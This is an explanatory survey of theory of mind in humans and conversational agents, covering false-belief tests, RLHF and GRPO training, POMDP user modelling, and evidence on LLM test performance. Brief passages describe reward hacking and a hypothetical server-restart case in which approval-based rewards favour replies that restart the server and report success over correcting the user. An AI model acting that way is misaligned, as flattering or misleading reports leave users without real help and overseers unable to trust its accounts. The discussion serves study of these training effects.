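# Theory of mind and reinforcement learning in conversational agents

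## Background: reading minds, language models and learning from reward

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict their behaviour. Mental states include beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge, which other people can only infer. Psychologists have studied this capacity since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then, far more, in young children. It matters for conversational agents, the programs that people talk to in ordinary language, because people rarely spell out everything they believe and want. Developers now build most of these agents on large language models, which they train partly by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns a numerical reward.

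### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees. They proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them helps predict behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the everyday version as "belief-desire psychology". For example, someone who sees a woman searching her purse concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. Both the desire and the belief are needed to explain the search.

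Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage who could not reach some bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box or reaching out with a rod. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff thought she was attributing a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they also offered rival explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of actions, or picking what she would have done in the cage herself. They granted that the first experiment could not decide between these explanations. The field has faced this problem ever since, because a subject can answer a question about a mind correctly by following a rule that doesn't involve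 minds.

The false-belief task removes one such rule, which is to answer from the facts and ignore the character. That rule works when the character's belief matches the facts, so Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave the character a false belief in a 1983 study of children aged three to nine. A character puts an object in one place and leaves. While he is gone, someone moves it, and the child has to say where he will look when he comes back. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, reprints the results. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory does not explain much of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered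 wrongly.

Wimmer and Perner then continued the story, with the character wanting either to deceive a rival about where the object is or to tell a friend the truth. Of the children who had worked out where he would look, 85% also worked out that he would send the rival to the new place and the friend to the old one. Because he wrongly believes the object is still in the old place, his lie would lead the rival to it and his sincere answer would lead the friend to an empty cupboard. To predict what he will say, a child has to track both his belief and his intention.

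The best-known version of the task, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1985, runs as follows:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne moves the marble to her own box.
4. Sally comes back.

The experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, where she wrongly believes it is. As control questions, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. Young children who fail the test name the object's real location consistently, so they are not guessing. According to OECS, children across cultures move from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still disagree about whether infants have some grasp of false beliefs.

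Questions like these are classified by order, the number of minds nested in them. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is a second-order one. Children find second-order questions harder and manage them at around six or seven. Nesting can go on indefinitely in principle, but Premack and Woodruff put the comfortable human limit at about four steps.

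Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned the task into short texts for computer programs, with milk in place of the marble. Anne and Sally enter a kitchen, and Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. In the true-belief story, Sally stays and watches. In the false-belief story, she leaves before the move. In the second-order story, she also leaves before the move, but then Anne goes out and Sally comes back in. The containers are transparent, so Sally sees the milk in the pantry, and Anne does not know that she has seen it.

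| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The control questions help detect programs that always give the same answer. In the false-belief story, a program that always names the first container gets three of the four questions right and misses only the one about reality. For either belief question, no fixed answer is correct in all three stories. Current language models usually pass the classic versions of these tests, though researchers dispute what passing shows.

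### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A language model starts out as a network that predicts text. During pretraining, developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the common name "post-training" for everything afterwards.

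A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The resulting model already behaves like a conversational agent.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and something else scores them. The score, called the reward, is a single number with no explanation. The policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In a language model, it consists of the probabilities the model gives to possible replies, given the conversation so far. Training changes the policy so that replies with high rewards become more probable.

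Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases its rewards on people's preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The reward model then scores large numbers of new replies. Because it only approximates what people like, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as.

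Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on a simple program rather than anyone's opinion. The program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a very simple version. The company's researchers took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and instructed the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the prescribed markers, but not on the quality of the reasoning. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. A model that reasons before answering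 mainly because of such training is called a reasoning model.

This first model's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-thought. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore combined the methods in four stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then fine-tuned the model again on a broader mix. In a last round of reinforcement learning, reward models also scored the helpfulness and safety of answers to general requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek's pipeline as the de facto reference for this kind of training.

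In that last round, the preferences behind the helpfulness scores came from people only indirectly. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of replies four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs on which it showed a clear preference. They used the preference scores only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps. They found that longer training on these scores could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at what the developers wanted.

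### How GRPO turns scores into learning

A raw reward of 1 means little by itself. A right answer is more worth reinforcing when the model usually gets the question wrong than when it nearly always gets it right. Training therefore needs a baseline to compare rewards against. Proximal policy optimization, the older standard method, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves computation by dropping the additional network. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards with one another.

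For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much a change in an answer's probability can improve the training objective within one update, and it penalizes the policy for moving far from a reference model.

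Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and two answers are correct. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Answers with the rarer outcome get advantages of larger magnitude. If six of the eight answers were correct, each correct one would get +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

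If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. When $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update on a prompt equals this standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the right answers and the wrong ones. Learning is therefore strongest when the group splits evenly. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers are right or all are wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, this happens about one time in ten for a question that the model gets right 25% of the time, and about two times in three for a question that it gets right 5% of the time.

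Researchers have since proposed variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every response gets the same reward. The original is still used, for instance in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

### A server that is not down

In a hypothetical case, a user tells an assistant, "The database server is down. Please restart it." The assistant can run commands on the server and read its logs, which show that the server is running normally. It accepts only encrypted connections, and the user's program lacks the setting that turns encryption on, so the server rejects it. To the user, this looks the same as a server that is down, because the program cannot reach its data either way.

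The user asks for a restart because they falsely believe the server is down. They want to reach the data again, but a restart won't help and will disconnect everyone else. The user is in Sally's position, and the assistant is like the child who saw the marble move. "What does the user think is wrong?" is a first-order question. "Does the user think the assistant also believes the server is down?" is a second-order question, and the answer affects how the assistant should explain the mistake.

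Still, the assistant has a harder job than the child. The child learns from the Sally-Anne story who was in the room and when, while the assistant has to work out what the user has and has not seen from one message and a log file. A user whose server really had crashed might have typed the same words. The assistant also has to choose a reply, not just predict that the user will probably ask for another restart. A good reply would explain what the logs show and offer to add the missing setting.

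Suppose developers train a model on this request with GRPO, and two of its eight sampled replies point out the missing setting while the other six restart the server and report success. If the reward is 1 when the user's program connects and 0 when it does not, each correction gets an advantage of +1.73 and each restart gets −0.58. Suppose instead that the reward is a thumbs-up given before the user tries to connect, and that this user likes prompt service and dislikes contradiction. The same formula then gives each restart +0.58 and each correction −1.73. If all eight replies had restarted the server, the model would have learned nothing from either reward. The developers could also reward the model for correctly answering a quiz question about what the user believes, but it might learn to answer perfectly and still restart the server instead of pointing out the missing setting.

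The case leaves three questions open. Does modelling this user mean keeping a written note, holding a set of probabilities, having a certain pattern of internal activity, or simply giving the right reply? Do language models do this, or do they reach their right answers another way? And what does a model learn when developers reward it for correct answers about minds, for successful conversations, or for the user's approval?

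## The user's mind as a hidden state

Modelling a user can mean several things, of which holding a set of probabilities has the best-developed mathematics. The assistant in the server case can read the logs but cannot see what the user believes. It can assign a probability to each thing the user might believe, revise those probabilities after every message, and choose the reply with the best expected result. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets evidence about the state but never sees it directly.

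### From a message to a reply

Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the formal definition in a review of voice systems. Its parts fit a conversation like this:

| Part | In a conversation | In the server case |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | what matters but the agent cannot see | whether the user thinks the server is down |
| Action $a$ | a reply, or a command the agent runs | explain, fix silently or ask |
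| Observation $o$ | what the user writes | "Please restart the server" |
| Transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | how a reply changes the user's mind | an explanation usually corrects the belief |
| Observation probability $P(o \mid s', a)$ | how likely a user in that state is to write those words | 0.6 or 0.1 |
| Reward $r(s, a)$ | how good the reply is for a user in that state | 10, 4 or −2 |
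| Discount factor $\gamma$ | how much less later rewards count | 1, since the exchange is short |
| Starting distribution $b_0$ | what the agent assumes beforehand | 0.5 for each possibility |

The agent's probability distribution over states is its state estimate. Engineers usually say "belief state", which is awkward here because the user's beliefs are part of what the agent is estimating. After the agent has taken action $a$ and observed $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old estimate $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

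$$b'(s') = \eta \, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts how the user's mind has changed since the last turn, given what the agent did. The probability in front of it gives more weight to states that make the new message likely, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant notices the rejected connections in the log before the user has written anything. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the user falsely believing that the server is down, and 0.5 to the user knowing that it is running. The user then writes, "Please restart the server." Someone with the false belief would write this with probability 0.6. Someone who knows the server is running might still want a restart, perhaps to load a new configuration, but only with probability 0.1. The assistant has not yet done anything to change the user's mind, so the update is simply:

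$$P(\text{false belief} \mid \text{request}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

To choose a reply, the assistant also needs a reward for each option. Explaining the real fault earns 10 if the user holds the false belief and −2 otherwise, because it wastes the time of someone who already knows. Silently adding the missing setting earns 4 either way. The assistant can also ask a question that reveals what the user believes, for a reward of −1, and then explain the fault to a mistaken user or silently fix the problem for anyone else.

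| Reply | Expected value before the request | Expected value after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 | about 8.3 |
| Fix silently | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then choose | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6 | about 8.1 |

Before the request, explaining and fixing are equally good, and asking is better than either. After it, explaining at once is slightly better than asking, because the message has already provided most of the information that asking would. With these rewards, asking is best whenever the probability of the false belief is between 1/6 and 5/6. At a probability of 0.7, an assistant that considered only the most likely state would explain, which is worth 6.4, although asking is worth 7.2.

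The sum in the update starts to matter once the assistant has replied. If an explanation corrects the false belief nine times out of ten, giving one lowers the probability of that belief from 0.86 to about 0.09. If the user then writes "Please restart the server" again, the probability rises to 0.36, and asking becomes the best reply. Estimating the belief and choosing a reply are separate steps, corresponding to literal and functional theory of mind respectively.

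### Voice systems that tracked goals

Engineers introduced POMDPs into dialogue systems to handle misheard speech, not mistaken users. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, explains that speech recognition errors are widespread and no system can detect them reliably, so a system can never be certain of the state of a conversation. Young and colleagues report that recognisers of the time got 15% to 30% of words wrong in cars and public places. Conventional systems followed a hand-written flowchart and kept only one interpretation at each turn. A POMDP system tracked several, so a caller who repeated a request could eventually be understood even if the recogniser never ranked the right words first.

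The state in these systems usually had three parts: the user's goal (say, a Chinese restaurant in the centre), what the user had actually just said, and a record of the dialogue so far. A typical reward was 20 points for a successful dialogue minus one for each turn, and reinforcement learning searched for a policy to maximize this reward. One experiment in the review used simulated tourists who asked about hotels, restaurants and bars in a fictitious town. With few recognition errors, all the systems did about equally well. As errors increased, a system with a state estimate and hand-written rules for replying beat the conventional one, and a system that had learned its policy by reinforcement learning did better still, so tracking the user and learning how to reply each helped.

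Scaling up was hard because even a moderately sized system could have more than ten billion states. Engineers therefore grouped similar goals together and trained the policy on a short summary of the estimate, typically 5 to 25 features. One widely used algorithm needed around 100,000 dialogues, more than real users would tolerate, so developers trained against user simulators, programs that play the user. Young and colleagues warn that the training is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator". A policy could score very well with the simulator it was trained on and then do poorly with real callers, so they recommend testing on a different simulator.

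The user's beliefs about the world played almost no part in this work. The closest application in the review is troubleshooting, where a system could check the state of a modem and send test signals as well as talk to the caller. But the usual three-part state has no place to record a caller's mistaken belief that the modem is broken.

### Working back from actions to beliefs and desires

The server example simply assumed the probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. Inverse planning is a way to derive them. A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do, and an observer can run the same reasoning backwards. In the account of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, people expect others to plan more or less rationally, and infer the mental states behind an action by inverting that expectation with Bayes' rule:

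$$P(\text{belief, desire} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief, desire}) \, P(\text{belief, desire})$$

The first factor on the right comes from a model of planning. In a common model, an action's probability grows exponentially with how well it serves the user's desire, given their belief, which allows for some mistakes. A user who wants their data is likely to request a restart if they think the server is down, but unlikely to if they know it is running, because a restart would then be pointless. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) showed in a simple animated world that the inferred goal can also predict behaviour in circumstances the observer has never seen.

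One action can fit several combinations of belief and desire, so the observer has to infer both together. Julian Jara-Ettinger has described theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The inferred reward depends on what the observer thinks the person believes. If a user asks for a server restart and the assistant assumes the user knows the server is running, it has to conclude that the user wants the restart for some reason other than bringing the server back up.

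Somebody also has to list the possible beliefs and desires in advance, which is feasible for a grid of rooms but not for open conversation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose hypotheses about a person and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule.

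They tested this on a character looking for lunch. The character starts where it can see only an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until it sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and then goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible inference is that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o had 20 hypotheses to choose from and gave this one a probability of 1.2% when asked directly, 11.9% when told to reason step by step, and 48.4% as part of the combined method. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the character turned back anyway, the combined method gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%. Two other methods that prompt a model to reason in rounds became more confident that the character liked Chinese food best, mistaking its second choice for its favorite.

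Having a program do the arithmetic helped some smaller models but made no difference for GPT-4o, so current models probably gain little from it. On a benchmark about people searching for things in an apartment, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy at inferring their goals from 34.0% to 67.5%, close to the human score of 74.0%. But on questions where the person held a false belief, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%, while an older inverse-planning system built on a much smaller model got 68.0% right. Bayes' rule cannot correct a language model's poor estimates of what a mistaken person would do.

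### When the user has a model of the assistant

Users choose their words partly by guessing what the assistant already knows. An assistant that takes this into account needs a model of the user that contains the user's model of the assistant. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi formalized this nesting in 2005 as the interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes the other agent's state estimate, preferences and way of reasoning. They limited the nesting to a chosen level. An agent at level 0 treats others as part of the environment, an agent at level 1 models others as level 0, and so on. Each level adds a great deal of computation because the agent must track probabilities over other agents' probabilities.

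*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies inverse planning to interactions between two agents. Its model infers whether one agent means to help or hinder the other from how it affects the other's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. Recognising help requires some idea of what the other agent is trying to do.

It is less clear how many levels a conversational agent needs. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) cites an argument that people and AI systems need at least second-order models of each other. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) points out that people struggle with higher-order questions. An assistant that stopped at two levels would therefore probably lose little in ordinary conversation.

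The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, applies a short version of this nesting to a single utterance. Suppose a user writes, "Some of my queries fail." Read literally, the sentence is true whether only some of them fail or all of them do, so a literal listener with no other information gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The model's speaker anticipates this listener and prefers sentences that make the listener assign a higher probability to the truth. If every query fails, that probability is 1 after "all" and 0.5 after "some", so in the simplest version the speaker says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If only some queries fail, "some" is the only true choice, so the speaker always says it. A listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

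This is useful evidence for the assistant, because a missing encryption setting would make every query fail. But the inference depends on what the user knows. Someone who has tried only two of their ten queries may say "some" because they haven't checked the rest. Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller found in 2013 that human listeners stop reading "some" as "not all" when the speaker has seen only part of the situation.

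### Learning how others behave

All these models assume that people reason roughly as the equations prescribe. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind dropped that assumption in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict the actions of simulated agents in a small grid world. One part of the network condensed an agent's past behaviour into a description of its character, another summarised the agent's actions so far in the current episode, and a third used both to make the prediction. In a test inspired by Sally and Anne, the researchers moved an agent's target while the agent could not see it, and the network correctly predicted that the agent would keep heading for the old place. Gelpí and colleagues note that such a network can extrapolate from only a few of a new agent's actions, but that deep learning systems may solve these tasks by shortcuts.

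*Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling* (Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, 2021) combines reinforcement learning with a learned model of the opponent in an agent that bargains over second-hand goods. Before each move, the agent considers what it could say, predicts how its opponent would respond, and estimates how good the resulting position would be. It then favours moves that have good expected outcomes and are probable under a policy trained earlier with reinforcement learning. The agent learns from data how listeners react, whereas Rational Speech Acts assumes a rational listener.

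The agent came in two versions. The explicit one first classifies its opponent as one of seven types, from cooperative to aggressive, and bases its prediction on that. The implicit one predicts the response directly from the conversation. Both played against rule-based simulated opponents whose type they were not told:

| Agent | Agreement rate, all opponents | Utility, all opponents | Reward, all opponents | Agreement rate, cooperative opponents | Agreement rate, competitive opponents |
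|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Implicit model | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Explicit model | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The explicit version reached about 20% more agreements than the reinforcement-learning baseline. It also earned over 20% more utility, which measures how good the price was and counts a failed deal as zero. It did this even though it guessed the opponent's type correctly only 44% of the time on average, compared with 14% by chance. Its accuracy reached about 69% after the opponent had taken six turns. It pushed cooperative opponents to lopsided prices and gave competitive ones fairer deals.

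The comparison does not isolate the benefit of knowing the opponent's type, because the baseline could not look ahead. The implicit version looked ahead without identifying a type and earned almost the same reward as the explicit one. It reached fewer agreements, but the explicit version had the advantage of training with each opponent's true type, a label that is not available in real negotiations.

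PUMA, a counselling agent from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, brings the whole scheme to language models. It talks to people who are ambivalent about changing a habit, and the hidden state is how ready they are: not yet considering change, considering it, or preparing for it. Prompted language models estimate the client's present stage, predict how each possible move would affect it, and write the reply. PUMA chooses the move $a$ with the lowest score:

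$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{remaining uncertainty about the client}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\text{pref}}(\text{client's next response})\big]$$

The second term is small when the client is likely to respond in the way the designers prefer. The first term makes lower uncertainty a benefit in itself, which it is not in the POMDP. PUMA may therefore ask questions whose answers would not change what it does, whereas in the server example a question was worth asking only because the answer could improve the next reply.

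With an eight-billion-parameter model, PUMA brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52.0% for the best competing agent. The figure fell to 55.2% when the researchers kept the state estimate but removed the predictions and the scoring of moves, so most of the advantage on this measure came from those two parts rather than from knowing the client's current stage. The estimate alone accounted for about half of the gain in average progress. Clients moved up 1.07 stages with the competitor, 1.35 with the estimate alone and 1.62 with the full system. A language model played the clients, so these figures don't show how well PUMA would work with people. An automated judge also rated PUMA's replies above those of human counsellors, which is a reason to treat its ratings with caution.

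### Does the user model have to be explicit?

In principle, an agent without a separate user model can behave exactly like an agent with one. The state estimate depends only on the starting assumptions and the conversation so far, so any policy that maps estimates to replies is equivalent to one that maps conversations to replies. A language model already has the conversation in its input, and model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy that maps conversations to replies without learning to predict users. In the server case, the agent might learn to explain the fault whenever the user asks for a restart and the logs look normal. This rule gives the same reply as the full calculation without estimating what the user believes.

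An agent with an explicit model and an agent with the one-line rule respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose the user is a senior engineer who hates being lectured, so that an unnecessary explanation is worth −20 instead of −2. After the request, explaining is worth only about 5.7, while asking is still worth 8.1. The agent with the explicit model can switch to asking as soon as it has the new number, but the agent with the one-line rule needs more training. *Learning from other minds* makes a related argument that models that treat others merely as cues to reward underestimate human social learning, because people can draw flexible inferences from a single observation, which requires a model of how hidden mental states cause actions.

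An explicit model is also easier to check, because a developer who sees the assistant lecture an expert can look up the 0.86 and find the assumption that produced it. Cuzzolin considers this the main reason to give machines a theory of mind, which should explain why people act as they do as well as predict what they will do.

However, an explicit model covers only what its designers thought to include, such as callers' goals, seven bargaining styles or three stages of readiness. If the user's misconception is not on the list, the model cannot identify it by updating. A large network that learns from conversations has no such list. It may still develop something like an estimate of the user's state in its internal activity, because that would help it predict what people say next, or it may learn a collection of one-line rules. Both would produce the same replies in familiar conversations,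 so telling them apart requires testing the network on unfamiliar cases or examining its internal activity.

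## What passing a false-belief test shows

Correct answers to Sally-Anne questions are the best-known evidence that language models work out what people believe. The argument from those answers has three steps:

1. Language models answer false-belief questions correctly.
2. The best explanation is that they represent what the characters believe.
3. So they have a theory of mind, at least in some sense.

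Few researchers now deny that models get the well-known false-belief stories right. Researchers disagree about whether shortcuts (rules that give the right answers without the intended reasoning) would explain this just as well, and about what "having" a theory of mind means for a machine.

### Correct answers on standard stories

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) set off the debate by testing a series of language models on false-belief stories. The final version, published in 2024 after Kosinski revised the stories in response to reviewers, covers 11 models and 40 tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, so that models could not simply recall them from their training data.

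Half the tasks follow the Sally-Anne pattern. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The other half involve misleading labels. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn) and one about what she tells a friend she has found (a bag of chocolate).

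Each task also has three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In these stories, Sam looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin phones and tells her to ignore the label. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories. That makes eight stories with two answers each, and a model had to get all 16 answers right to solve the task. A model that always repeated the label would predict Sam's belief correctly in the original story and in the one with the correct label, but not in the other two.

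GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and most of the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski puts GPT-4 level with six-year-olds, based on a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children. This comparison is rough because the children took other versions of the test, usually with more lenient scoring. The controls greatly lowered the older models' scores. For example, davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, solved 60% of the tasks without the controls and only 20% with them, so it would have given many of its right answers whether or not the character was mistaken.

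*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people on a wider range of tests. About 50 people took each test, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each took it in 15 separate sessions. On false-belief stories, the people and all three models made almost no errors, even when the stories were new. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony and hints, but did worse than them at recognising a faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear.

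They then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she did not, and GPT-4 got every such question right. It had apparently made the same inference on the original question without committing to it. Llama 2 outscored people on the original question, but the correct answer to that question is always "no", and follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 tended to answer that the character did not know, regardless of the story. The original scores therefore underestimated GPT-4 and overestimated Llama 2.

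Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested deeper nesting with true-or-false statements about seven new stories. They count the person doing the reasoning as one of the minds, so "I think you believe" is order 2, and the usual question about where Sally will look belongs there too. For the human baseline, they collected 29,259 responses from adults in the UK, each to a single statement. The table shows the percentage of statements about mental states that the two best models and the people judged correctly:

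| Order, counting the reasoner | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

The human figure is the share of statements that the majority answered correctly, which is probably higher than a typical individual's score. Street and colleagues report that GPT-4 exceeded adults at order 6, but their statistical test found no significant difference there. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at order 5, where people did better. Each order has only 14 different statements, which the researchers presented in four ways. An older Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and scored 50%, because half the statements were true.

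GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results show when models reached human scores, not what the best current models can do.

### The transparent bag

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded to Kosinski's first version by changing the stories slightly so that the character was no longer mistaken. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he gave GPT-3.5 this version of the popcorn story: A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The bag is transparent plastic, so anyone can see what it holds, but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label.

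GPT-3.5 then had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%, although Sam can see the popcorn. It did better on a second sentence, about what Sam loves eating, where it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure on this sentence too, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space in the prompt that made "chocolate" more likely than "popcorn". An extra space has nothing to do with what Sam believes, so this is evidence that GPT-3.5's answers depended on more than her belief.

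Ullman tried seven other alterations, four of them to the story about John, Mark and the cat:

| Alteration | Right answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
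| The cat's containers are transparent | the new place | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | the new place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | the new place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | the new place | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but cannot do 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, so it would be odd to say it has learned 99% of multiplication. Similarly, GPT-3.5 may have learned that the person in this kind of story looks in the wrong place.

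The altered story with the phone call is confusing because Mark tells John what happened while he was away, but the story still ends by stating that John does not know. Errors on the transparent-bag story and the question about Mark are harder to attribute to unclear wording.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on a broader set of tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. In one of their stories, a new engineer finds a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files", and her boss tells her to ignore the label. They too found that models that passed standard stories failed on altered ones, and concluded that shallow rules could explain the successes.

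In *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), Melanie Sclar and colleagues automated the search for failures with a program called ExploreToM, which assembles stories in which characters enter, leave, talk to one another and move objects. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to look for combinations of these events that are difficult for a given model. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the program chose the stories for being hard, these figures do not estimate how often the two models fail on ordinary stories, but they do show that the models could not follow many simple sequences of events. Sclar and colleagues attribute the failures partly to poor tracking of the facts. A model that has lost track of who was in the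 room when an object moved cannot work out where anyone thinks the object is, however well it understands false beliefs.

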